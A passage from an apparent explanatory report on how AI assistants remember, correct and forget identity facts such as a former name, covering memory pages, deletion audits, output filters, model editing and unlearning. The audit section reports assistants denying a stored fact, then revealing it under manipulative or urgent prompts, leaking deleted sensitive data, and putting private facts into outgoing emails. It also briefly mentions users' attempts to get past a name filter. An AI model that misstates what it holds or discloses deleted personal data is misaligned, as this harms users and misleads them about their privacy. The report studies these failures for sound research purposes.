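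Programmers ran into this paradox with Git, a widely used tool for tracking changes to code. Git records an author's name with every change, and a file called a mailmap links former names to current ones, so the file that replaces an old name also lists it. In *Hashed mailmap support*, carlson (2020) proposed storing a hash of the old name instead, a code that software can compute from the name but cannot directly turn back into it. The proposal was for people who want to stop using a name completely, for example after a gender transition or leaving an abusive partner.

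This design is weak because anyone can compute the hashes of likely names and see which one matches. carlson admitted this and called the design "obfuscation, not security". Hagger (2023), in *Improving support for name changes in git*, objected that it was still too easy for others to work out the old name. Dekker (2022), in *Wildcards in mailmap to hide transgender people's deadnames*, defended the more limited goal of keeping new people from finding her old name, arguing that people who knew her before her transition will probably never forget it.

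A keyed hash is harder to attack, because nobody can compute it without a secret key. Saleh and colleagues tested one as a filter on new memories. When a user deletes a fact, the system saves a keyed hash of the attribute and its value together, such as "name: Daniel", and blocks that pair from being saved again. The filter never stores the value in readable form. It could stop a letter from Dana's bank from restoring her old name to memory, and because the attribute is part of the hash, it need not block a note about a colleague called Daniel. But it catches only exact matches, so it would miss "daniel" in lower case. It also doesn't remove copies already in memory, and in the tests the agents kept revealing deleted codes from old summaries while the filter was on.

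A name is easier to handle because the old one has a replacement, so the memory can state only the new name: "User's name is Dana. Use no other name." A diagnosis or a former partner that the user just doesn't want to hear about has no such replacement.

### Do instructions not to mention something work?

They often do, but they seem to be weakest when they matter most. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. One example is asking for the capital of France without "Paris". Let P₀ be the probability that the model would give the word if nobody had forbidden it. The chance that it gave the word anyway was roughly

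σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

This rises from about 5% when P₀ is near 0 to about 45% when it is near 1. If Dana's old CV is in the prompt and the model has reached the line for the applicant's name, "Daniel" is the likely next word, so P₀ is high and the instruction is least reliable. In a chat about soup, the instruction would nearly always work, but the model would be very unlikely to write "Daniel" even without it.

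An instruction that names a forbidden word can make that word more likely. In Rana's experiment this happened in 27% of the failures, but also in 13% of the successes. In most failures, the instruction seemed to have too little effect rather than to backfire. The test was also harder than ordinary use, because the model had to answer in a single word and the forbidden word was the natural answer. A current assistant writing a full letter has more room to avoid a name and is probably better at following instructions.

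In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 5,000 artificial prompts of the form "do not mention X", followed by varying amounts of other text. Most of the models were more likely to produce X soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of other text. The researchers compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and end up thinking of one.

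However, any recent mention of a word may make it more likely to appear, so this comparison doesn't show that the prohibition itself is the cause. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest models in the study, showed little or no such effect.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept was generally easiest to detect in the models' internal activity when the prompt simply mentioned it, harder when the prompt told the model to avoid it, and much harder when the concept was absent. So an instruction not to mention "Daniel" is probably better than a plain note containing the name, and clearly worse than a prompt without it. Like a stale fact, a hidden one can also affect an answer without appearing in it. When a user asks for advice about moving house, a note not to bring up her divorce still puts the divorce in the prompt.

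Keeping the fact out of the prompt is safer. Some memory systems appear to do this when they "forget", by ranking unused records lower over time. *Always-On Agents* found that this is the dominant approach and notes that the right query can still retrieve such a record. A firm rule that excludes certain files or chats unless the user asks for them would be more reliable than a low rank, and unlike an instruction, it doesn't have to name what it excludes.

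### Filters that block a name

Software can also check the model's output and stop it when a forbidden name appears. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". According to The Independent's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name*, people tried and failed to get around the block with riddles and ciphers. One user changed their name to David Mayer in the settings and asked ChatGPT to read it back, which also failed. Within days ChatGPT could write the name again, but The Independent reported that several other names still produced an error.

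Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* concluded that OpenAI had hard-coded the blocks. Another blocked name was Brian Hood, about whom ChatGPT had made false statements. OpenAI did not explain the "David Mayer" block to The Independent, so its purpose is uncertain.

The filter was far better than an instruction at stopping an exact string, but much less selective. Many people are called David Mayer, and the block applied to all of them. TechRound reported that unrelated tasks failed when a blocked name appeared in text the user supplied. The block also drew attention to the blocked name, because ChatGPT stopped mid-reply.

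A filter that applied only to Dana's account would avoid some of this. It could ask the model to rewrite a draft instead of ending the chat, and store "Daniel" as a keyed hash to compare with the hash of each word in the draft. But it could still miss a nickname, or wrongly flag a colleague called Daniel or the certificate on which the old name is correct. It seems most useful as a last check on text that is about to leave the account, such as an email or an application, where one wrong name can do the most damage.

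### When hiding is the better choice

Dana may want to keep her degree certificate, tax records and references, which carry the name "Daniel", because an employer might ask for them. Deleting every file that contains the name, and every reply that used one of those files, could destroy years of work. She would be better off if the assistant removed the name from its notes, rewrote the summary and left the documents where they are, opening one only when she asks for it.

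Hiding is also better when the user may change her mind, because the system can undo it at once, while a thorough erasure is permanent. A separation can end in reconciliation, and someone trying out a new name may go back to the old one. The divorcing man in Pinter and colleagues' interviews hesitated even to block memories of his wife, and he would have had more reason to hesitate before deleting them.

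In other cases the user cannot reasonably delete the source. Dana needs the messages from her bank even if they are addressed to Daniel, and she connected her inbox to get help with replies, which she would lose by disconnecting it. Keeping the name out of memory and checking outgoing drafts is probably the best she can do until the bank updates its records.

Erasing a fact is worth its drawbacks when the record itself is the danger. For the woman who changed her name to escape an abuser, an instruction not to mention "Anna Reed" is another record linking the two names, which he could find if he ever got into her account. The same is true of a user whose family would punish her for leaving a religion. A button labelled "Don't mention this again" could easily lead either of them to think the information is gone. OpenAI's help page states that it isn't, but a user in that position needs to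 see this next to the button, before she relies on it.

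## What today's assistants let users change, and what audits find afterwards

A user has effective control over an identity fact if she can see it and change it, and the change holds. A correction holds if later replies use the new value, and an erasure holds if the old value does not come back. The companies' help pages are good evidence of what users can see and change, but only testing can show whether a change holds.

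### Seeing and changing a fact

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each have a page where users can read and edit what the assistant remembers. Copilot also has a page for managing memories. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) used Copilot's page to delete every memory at once in *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of five assistants, but they do not describe how to correct a single memory.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Copilot |
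|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A summary, or a list of saved memories | A summary sorted into categories | A list of short topics | A page for managing memories |
| Correcting a fact | Type a correction into the summary, or say so in a chat | Edit the summary, or type an instruction | Edit the topic, or say so in a chat | Unclear |
| Deleting a fact | Delete the memory, then each source | Remove it from the summary, then delete chats | Delete the topic, then delete chats | Delete all memories, then delete chats |
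| History of changes | For saved memories, on some plans | Yes | None mentioned | Unclear |
| Stated timing | Up to 30 days for deleted chats and for logs | Unclear | Edits apply from the next conversation | Unclear |

A list makes it easier to tell whether a fact is gone, because each entry has its own delete button, while a summary can omit a fact that the assistant still uses. Some users miss the list. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one person who had relied on saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" called the change "really disruptive". Users can switch back where the option is available, so Dana could check both views for "Daniel".

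ChatGPT can also show sources under a reply, such as the chat, file or email that contributed to it. If "Daniel" appears in a letter, the sources may lead Dana to the copy of the name that caused it. OpenAI warns that the sources may not include everything that shaped the reply.

Claude's list seems the easiest to correct. In Anthropic's example, which is close to Dana's, a user corrects her company's old name in one file, and Claude uses the right name in every later conversation. But if the old name is in several files, she has to edit each one.

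In the new version of Claude, according to Anthropic, memories made from a deleted chat stay until the user deletes them as well, whereas the older system removed a deleted conversation from its memory summary within 24 hours. But if a user turns off the setting that lets Claude save sensitive topics, Claude removes the ones it has already saved. It never saves immigration status or government ID numbers, even on request.

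Gemini's memory summary, new in November 2026, sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Keverenge reported that users can edit the summary directly and view a history of changes. The history could help someone undo a mistaken edit, but it might also keep a user's old name visible.

The summary works only if the user has turned on Keep Activity, which lets Google save her conversations. For spoken chats in Gemini Live, Google says it saves both transcripts and audio. So Dana can inspect what Gemini has concluded about her only while Google keeps the material it drew on. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* also describes a Personal context page for things users have told Gemini to remember, such as "Don't forget that I'm an English teacher". If her account still has this page, she should check it too.

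In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, the reporter Ellis (2026) tested the new summary by telling Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats. Afterwards Gemini could not say how many cats she had, but its answer still mentioned that she had changed something about cats. That detail was harmless here, but for a woman hiding from an abuser, a remark that she had recently edited her name would reveal part of what she wanted to hide. This was a single test in the week of the launch, and Google may have changed the behaviour since.

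Ellis also found that the summary was always in English, even when it included a fact she had mentioned in Afrikaans. Translation could cause errors about gender, since a language such as Turkish uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", and an English summary might use the wrong pronoun.

### Removing "Daniel" from ChatGPT

Suppose Dana wants the name gone from ChatGPT completely. Going by OpenAI's help pages, she would have to do the following:

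1. Change the name on her account.
2. Rewrite the custom instructions that begin "I'm Daniel".
3. Disconnect Gmail, so that ChatGPT stops reading messages addressed to Daniel.
4. Delete every chat that contains the name, including those in which ChatGPT used her email. Disconnecting Gmail leaves these chats in place.
5. Open the archived chats, which have a separate page in the settings, and delete those that contain the name.
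6. Delete the old CVs and the certificate from Library.
7. Delete every saved memory that contains the name.
8. Correct the memory summary, preferably with "The user's name is Dana" and no mention of the old name.
9. Start a new chat, ask for a letter that needs a signature, and look at the sources under the reply.

The first eight of these nine steps take her to eight different places. OpenAI's list of places to remove information from covers steps 3 to 8. It leaves out the account name and the custom instructions, although ChatGPT can draw on both, according to the same help page.

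Step 4 is likely to take the longest. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, a user has to point at a chat, open its menu, choose "Delete" and confirm. If "Daniel" appears in 50 chats, Dana has to find them and then perform 200 actions. She could find them by searching a data export, which OpenAI suggests as a way to check which chats are still stored. She could also delete all her chats at once, but this includes the ones inside projects, and OpenAI cannot restore them.

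OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat does not delete a separately saved file, so removing the file takes another step. If she added her CV to a project, the copy there stays until she deletes the file or the project, unless a workspace policy removes it sooner.

The order of these steps also matters. OpenAI warns that if a user turns memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. The newer memory system also updates its summary continually, so if Dana corrected the summary first and put off deleting the chats until next weekend, "Daniel" might return in the meantime.

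Dana then has to wait for the changes to take effect. Deleted chats disappear from view at once, and OpenAI schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. It can also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Changes to memory take time to spread through the system, but OpenAI doesn't say how long. If ChatGPT signs a letter "Daniel" three days later, Dana can't tell whether she missed a copy, the deletion is still under way, or it has failed.

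If she only wants ChatGPT to call her Dana, steps 1, 2, 7 and 8 would probably fix most of the problem, and she could keep her documents and her connected inbox. Before sharing her screen, she can also open a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized", which leaves out her memories and custom instructions. Like "Don't mention this again", the summary's "Delete and turn off memory" option would not erase her old name, because it keeps past chats.

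### What users think memory is

Few people would work through that list unless they knew the name was in so many places. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought assistants remember things, using ChatGPT as the main example. They recruited the participants through an online questionnaire. Two researchers grouped the answers into themes after checking, on a fifth of the data, that they sorted answers the same way.

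Some participants believed that memory lasted only for one conversation. Someone who believes this might open a new chat to leave "Daniel" behind, which would not remove the stored copies. Others thought the company trained the model on their chats, in which case deleting a note might seem pointless. A third group came closer to how the products work. One of them imagined that the model picks out certain points and puts them in a separate "memory". Many said they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

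Participants wanted to give explicit consent when the system creates a memory, and to be able to review, edit, delete and sort memories afterwards. They also wanted to limit what the assistant uses a memory for, and to have a say over anything it infers about them.

All three of the better-documented assistants let users review and edit memories. If the user has allowed Claude to save sensitive topics, it shows a notice whenever it saves something on one, but not when it saves an ordinary detail such as a name. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project, and ChatGPT has a project-only memory option in at least some workspaces, so a user who is Sam at work and Samira at home could keep the two names apart. Users have the least control over inferences, because they can correct a guess only if the assistant displays it.

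The participants were few, young and mostly university-educated, and their experience was mostly with much older models. People may ask for more control in an interview than they would use. The participants liked not having to repeat themselves, and an assistant that asked permission to save every detail would take away some of that convenience.

### What the memory page leaves out

Jarin and colleagues checked whether memory pages show everything and whether deletion works. They tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people and gave each about 83 personal attributes in 11 categories, including names, gender, religion, nationality, health and family. They chose rare but plausible values so an assistant would be unlikely to produce one by chance.

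The researchers had a language model write conversations for these people, and a program typed them into the assistants' websites. In one version, the user mentioned the facts in passing while asking for help with ordinary tasks. In the other, the user pasted in a text, such as an email, containing the facts and phrases like "remember this", and asked the assistant to summarise or rewrite it. The audit, including the questions that followed, used about 3,800 sessions and 6 million tokens.

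To see what the assistants had saved, Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats but left the memory in place. They then looked at the memory page, asked each assistant what it remembered in general, and asked about every attribute separately. An attribute counted as found if it turned up at least once. After the ordinary conversations, they found these shares of the 83 attributes:

| Assistant | On the memory page | In answer to a general question | In answer to specific questions |
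|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

On average, the memory pages showed 21% of the attributes, while specific questions revealed 42%. The paper's abstract describes the difference as around 20%, which is correct in percentage points but makes the gap sound small. The pages showed only about half as many attributes as the questions revealed. With the pasted texts, the gap grew to 25.5 points.

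Claude's apparently perfect result in this comparison rests on two figures that don't cover exactly the same attributes. Across all three methods, Jarin and colleagues found 31% of the attributes in Claude, so about five of the 83 came up only in its answers. Gemini's zero is out of date because the audit took place months before Google released the memory summary.

The researchers had just deleted the chats, so some of the missing facts may have been in material made from those chats that the companies had not yet cleared, rather than in a hidden memory. Either way, a memory page without "Daniel" is weak evidence that the assistant no longer has the name.

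Asking the assistant what it remembers is not a reliable check either. Copilot denied having one invented user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in reply to a more manipulative prompt. With all memory turned on, Replika did not give a legal name in answer to direct questions, but gave it 75% of the time when the prompt demanded a quick completion or described an urgent situation. Copilot revealed an age only when a task required it. Dana should therefore test ChatGPT by asking it to write a letter, not by asking "What's my name?".

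The pasted texts pose a particular risk of bringing old names back into memory. From ordinary conversations, Claude saved none of the attributes that the researchers classed as identifiers, but it saved half of them, including legal names, from texts containing phrases like "remember this". If Dana pastes in an old letter containing such a phrase, an assistant could save "Daniel" again without her asking.

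### What came back after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted the memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and questioned the assistants again. They measured leakage, the share of answers that contained the fact they had asked about. The average leakage covers both kinds of training conversation and both kinds of question, direct and adversarial. The adversarial questions included tasks that required the fact, demands for an instant answer, and invented emergencies.

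| Assistant | Average leakage | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, adversarial | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.8% | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| Replika | 15.4% | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Copilot | 10.4% | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Gemini | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

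ChatGPT did worst when the researchers asked it directly. Before they deleted its memories, it gave the right fact in 35.0% of answers to direct questions about ordinary chats, and deletion removed only about a quarter of this leakage. In Copilot, deleting memories barely reduced leakage of facts from ordinary chats (24.8% before deletion and 23.8% after) but nearly eliminated leakage of facts from pasted text (33.3% before and 1.9% after). The paper does not explain this difference.

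Many of the facts that came back were about identity. ChatGPT brought up one user's coming-out history and estrangement from their parents, an H-1B work visa approval, a move to live with a partner, and a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis. After the pasted texts, it also revealed sexual orientation and relationship status. Copilot still gave names, family details and a domestic partnership. Replika disclosed that a user was bisexual and had had suicidal thoughts. Life events were the category that came back most often, at 20.0% after ordinary chats and 16.7% after pasted text.

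In a separate test, Gemini sent emails to an outside recipient with its memory still intact. The researchers counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the email but nowhere in the current conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) leaked at least once. The leaked attributes included a full legal name, a home address, immigration status, and an account of coming out as gay and being disinherited.

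This is the closest any study has come to the case of "Daniel" at the bottom of a job application. The researchers used prompts meant to set off such leaks, so the result does not measure how often they happen in everyday use. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants did not send emails on their own in the experiment.

### Guesses, delays and the judge

An assistant might give the right answer about a deleted fact by guessing. The best check would be to put the same questions to accounts that had never received the facts, but Jarin and colleagues describe no such accounts. They relied on the rarity of the values. Suppose an assistant remembers the fact in a share *r* of cases and guesses correctly in a share *g* of the rest. The measured leakage *L* is then

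L = r + (1 − r)g, so r = (L − g) / (1 − g).

A guessing rate of 1% would reduce ChatGPT's 26.7% to 26.0% real memory, and a rate of 10% would reduce it to 18.6%. In Ohrimenko's tests, models with no memory guessed far more of the facts about invented authors than about invented users, so the rate depends heavily on which facts are being guessed. A model would rarely guess an H-1B approval or ulcerative colitis, but it would often guess relationship status correctly because there are only a few likely values.

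Gemini and Claude are a rough substitute for the missing baseline. When asked the same direct questions after ordinary chats, they gave the right fact in 0.0% and 0.6% of answers, respectively. The questions alone therefore did not reveal the facts, although ChatGPT may simply be more willing to guess. A high number of wrong answers would suggest guessing, but the researchers, who labeled wrong answers separately, do not report how many there were after deletion.

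The 48-hour wait is a bigger problem. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete a chat permanently, so some of the leaks may have been delays rather than lasting failures. The Gemini results give some support for this. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so both stages of the test used the same instructions for deleting chats. Leakage on direct questions still fell between the stages, from 10.3% to 0 after ordinary chats and from 21.4% to 7.9% after pasted text. If the steps were the same, the extra time or the repeated deletion must have reduced the leakage.

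A delay in deletion can still hurt someone. A company can immediately stop its assistant from using a fact, even if erasing every copy takes a month. A user who deletes her old name on Monday and sends out applications on Wednesday needs the assistant to have stopped using it by then.

The deletion of ChatGPT's memory may also have been incomplete. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and all saved memories, but OpenAI introduced its new memory system in June 2026, the month their data collection began. If the test accounts already had it, those two actions may have left the memory summary untouched. The result would then be weaker evidence against the technology, but it would still reflect badly on the design, because a user who had clicked "Delete all" in both places would reasonably think she had deleted everything.

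GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, seems reliable enough for the large figures. It agreed with human labels on 99% of 500 sample answers, and the two human labellers rarely disagreed with each other. A 1% error rate matters only for the smallest results. Claude's 0.6% is about three of 498 answers (83 attributes, two invented people and three repetitions), and the judge could have misread them. The evidence that Claude leaks anything after deletion therefore comes mostly from the pasted texts.

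Two invented people are too few to say much about differences between users, and all the accounts were free. The ranking of the assistants may also have changed, because Anthropic replaced the version of Claude's memory that the researchers probably tested in August 2026, and Google has since added its summary. ChatGPT's and Replika's figures are high enough that a better experiment is unlikely to bring them down to zero, but the exact percentages aren't a good basis for choosing an assistant.

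The audit also tested only deletion. No published study seems to have checked whether a corrected name stays corrected in a commercial assistant, which is what Dana most needs to know. Researchers could easily test this by giving the name "Daniel" in one set of accounts and later correcting it to "Dana", while giving only "Dana" in a matched set. They could then ask the assistant for signed letters in both sets two days and five weeks after the correction. If "Daniel" appeared in the first set's letters but not the second's, it would almost certainly have come from memory.

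## Facts held in a model's weights: editing and unlearning

Dana can delete every chat, file and memory in her account without changing the model. If "Daniel" is also in the model's weights, correcting or removing it is much harder than changing a line of text. This is a serious problem for some people, though probably not for most users who have changed their name.

### How a name gets into the weights

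Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts a large body of text more accurately. An identity fact in that text can have a lasting effect on the weights, especially if it appears many times.

Some of the training text comes from the public web and inevitably includes private information, as *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) points out. Web text matters most for people whom others write about, such as authors, athletes and politicians. A model may have learned from thousands of pages that use a novelist's former name and only a few that use her current one.

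Users' chats are another source, if the user's settings allow training on them. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company does not train on temporary chats or the content of Team and Enterprise customers, so this mainly affects people with personal accounts who left the setting on.

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on patient letters, or an employer on personnel files, the names in them could end up in the weights, and the patients or employees might never find out. Because the collection is small and the model may be trained on it many times, the model seems more likely to memorize a name from it than a name that appears once on the web.

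Finally, a company can give each user an adapter, a small set of add-on weights that adjusts a shared model. This matters only to users of products that work this way. An adapter is much easier to delete than anything in the shared weights.

No published study seems to have measured how often a private person's former name can be recovered from an assistant's weights. The name is far more likely to be in a memory store. A few mentions in Dana's chats would be a tiny part of a training set, whereas a single saved memory can be added to every prompt. Jarin and colleagues used invented people in their audit and questioned the assistants within weeks, so the facts the assistants returned almost certainly came from stores.

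Dana could do a rough check of where the name comes from by asking about her past names in a temporary chat, with personalisation and web search off. If the model gives no information about her there but signs her letters "Daniel" in her usual account, the name is coming from a store.

### Changing one fact

Model editing means changing selected weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact. For example, a hypothetical novelist, Petra Moss, published *Harbour Grammar* under the name Peter Moss. Models trained on old reviews complete "The author of *Harbour Grammar* is" with "Peter Moss", and she wants them to write "Petra Moss".

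The best-known early method is ROME, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here the book, its author and "Peter Moss". A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer every token has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's state separately. Meng and colleagues first looked for the states that matter most when a model recalls a fact:

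1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its hidden states.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the numbers for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run, restoring one original state at a time, to see which ones brought the right answer back.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had the largest effect at that position.

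ROME therefore treats one matrix W in such a block as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying by W gives a value v = Wk, which carries what the model has learned about it. An edit takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject, and average the resulting keys to get k\*.
2. **Find the new value.** Search for a value v\* that makes "Petra Moss" the likely answer while leaving the model's completions of "*Harbour Grammar* is a" mostly as they were.
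3. **Change the matrix.** Replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the disturbance to other stored facts as small as possible. Multiplying the new matrix by the key shows that the edit does its job:

Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*.

Meng and colleagues tested this on false facts, so the model could not have already learned the new answers. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in practically every case with the original wording and in 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the right answer was more likely than the false one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Their later method MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), makes many edits at once by spreading them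 over several layers.

This design handles a change of name badly, because the model uses names as keys. The edit above changes the answer for one book. Whatever the model has learned about the novelist's childhood, prizes and other books stays under "Peter Moss", and each fact would need its own edit. Adding "Peter Moss is now called Petra Moss" might connect the two names, but it would also write into the weights the link that some people most want removed.

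### What an edit misses

| Question after the edit | What it tests | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Who wrote *Harbour Grammar*?" | A paraphrase | The model gives the old name |
| "Which novel did Petra Moss write?" | The reversed fact | The model has no answer |
| "Where was the author of *Harbour Grammar* born?" | A linked fact | The model answers from the old fact, or just says "Petra Moss" |
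| "Who published *Harbour Grammar*?" | Another fact about the same subject | The model says "Petra Moss" |

Published success rates can be very misleading for names. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual tests supply the correct answer as they go. If a model gets the first word wrong, the test inserts the right word before the model predicts the next one, and counts every match towards the score. A model that would have written "Peter Moss" could therefore get partial credit for the surname.

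Yang and colleagues compared these tests with ordinary question answering, in which the model writes its own answer and another model judges it. They asked, for example, whom the photographer Grete Stern had married. Across three models, average success fell from 96% to 39% with the original wording, and from 78% to 35% with paraphrases.

Those averages make the older methods look worse than they were, because they include very low scores for two newer methods, GRACE and WISE. Models edited with these two scored low because they often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information. ROME, an older method, was right 69% of the time on Llama 3, or 57% when the question was rephrased. That is much better than 39%, but still poor for someone's name. Repeated editing lowered average success further, to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits.

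Meng and colleagues acknowledged from the start that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so the reverse needs a separate edit. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that later work on a test called BAKE also found that an editing method can change a fact without changing the reverse lookup. If a woman divorces and remarries, an edited model might correctly name her new husband but fail to name her when asked who his wife is.

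Whether an edit carries over to related facts may depend on how the model learned its facts. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained small models from scratch on 1,000 invented families. With strong enough weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training, some models correctly inferred almost all the parents that the researchers had withheld. Edits to those models also carried over to related facts. But other models with the same settings failed, and all the models were trained only on short statements about relatives, so it is hard to say whether this would work in a commercial assistant.

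Studies disagree about how well models handle facts linked to an edited one. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on new facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could then state the new fact 97% to 100% of the time. But when asked to name the head of state of that person's country without writing out any steps, they were right only about 30% of the time. Before the change, they had answered 51% to 55% of such questions correctly from their original knowledge.

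Shi traced this to where in the model the new fact ends up. To answer, a model must first work out the country and then look up its head of state. The lookup depends on the middle layers, which still mostly represented the old country after fine-tuning, while the new one appeared only near the output. When Shi replaced the middle layers' state with the one the model normally has when reading the new country's name, accuracy rose sharply.

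Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains towards that state directly. If h is the edited model's state after reading "the country of citizenship of" the person, and e is the original model's state after reading the new country's name, it adds the penalty

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

to ordinary training. This raised accuracy on the linked questions to between 62% and 71%.

Petra Moss presents a further obstacle because the method needs a useful state to aim for. The models in Shi's tests had been trained on a great deal of text about the countries involved, but a model trained on hardly any text about "Petra Moss" has little to connect the new name to. The side effects are also worrying. Shi checked questions about other people that the models had answered correctly before. After ordinary fine-tuning on one fact, only 26% to 42% of the answers about the same kind of fact were still right, compared with 46% to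 66% with LEGIBLE. Correcting a fact about one author could therefore make answers about many others wrong.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, are more optimistic. They asked edited models linked questions in an ordinary chat and let them answer freely. ROME on Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for using the new fact correctly, compared with 6.4 for the unedited model. A judge model gave full marks to 57% of the answers and no marks to 24%.

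The two studies are compatible because Shi did not allow written steps, while the edited model in Ye and colleagues' test usually reasoned step by step. Once that model has written "The author is Petra Moss", it can read the sentence like any other text. Current assistants usually reason before answering hard questions, so Ye and colleagues' result is probably closer to everyday use. But roughly one answer in four still did not reflect the edit, and an assistant is unlikely to reason at length before it fills in a name on a form.

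Ye and colleagues also found that editing one fact about a subject affects answers about its other properties. After an edit with MEMIT, models asked about a different property of the same subject preferred the newly inserted answer to the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. The models were tested on plain text completion, which makes them look worse than testing them in a chat does.

Editing can correct a fact but is a poor way to erase it, because the old fact may be recoverable even after a successful edit. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split an edited matrix into components ordered by size. The edit was concentrated in the largest ones, so they removed those and asked the model again. The original answer came back in up to 62% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and they did not need to know what the edit had been. An ordinary ChatGPT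 user cannot do this, but anyone can download an open model and try.

### What it means to unlearn

Unlearning is meant to leave a model as if it had never seen certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the standard definitions. Let D be all the training data, F the part to forget, and R everything else. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce slightly different models. Write Θ_D for a model trained on D, Θ_R for one trained only on R, and ℒ for the probabilities of the different possible results. Unlearning is exact if

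ℒ(Unlearn(Θ_D, F)) = ℒ(Θ_R).

It is approximate if the two sides differ by no more than a chosen tolerance τ:

Dist(ℒ(Unlearn(Θ_D, F)), ℒ(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

The distance can compare the weights themselves or only the models' behaviour. In either case, the standard is a model trained without the data.

Unlearning a set of documents in this sense may not remove the fact Dana cares about. Suppose her old name is in her chats and also on a former employer's staff page. Even if a company unlearned her chats perfectly, the model might still produce "Daniel" because of the staff page. The forget set would have to include every text that contains or implies the name. Finding those texts is the same search problem as in her account, but on the scale of the whole web.

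Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers use "unlearning" for too many things, including training a model to refuse a question, making an answer less likely, or replacing it with another. If one of these methods prevents users from getting the model to reveal Dana's old name, she may not care whether the model's weights match those of a retrained model. But the difference matters when someone else can download the weights, or when the company changes the model later.

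### Retraining, in whole or in part

Retraining without the forget set is exact by definition, but it is extremely expensive for a large model and would have to be repeated for the next deletion request. Companies release new models often, so a cheaper option is to leave Dana's data out of the next one's training set. This is slow, and it works only if none of the new training text came from the old model, which might have copied the name into it.

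*Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated". The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard alone, and combines the models' answers. Each model trains on its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. To forget a document, the developer goes back to the copy saved before that document's slice and retrains only that model.

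Suppose a full training run takes 100 days and training time is proportional to the amount of data. With 20 shards, retraining one shard's model takes 5 days. If that training is split into 10 equally long stages, one per slice, erasing a random document requires redoing 5.5 stages on average, or 2.75 days of training.

The saving shrinks when many people ask at once, a limitation that *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also notes. If *k* requests fall at random on *S* shards, the expected number of shards affected is

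S(1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ).

With 20 shards and 50 requests, about 18 shards would need retraining. Retraining them from the start would take about 92 days, almost as long as retraining the whole system.

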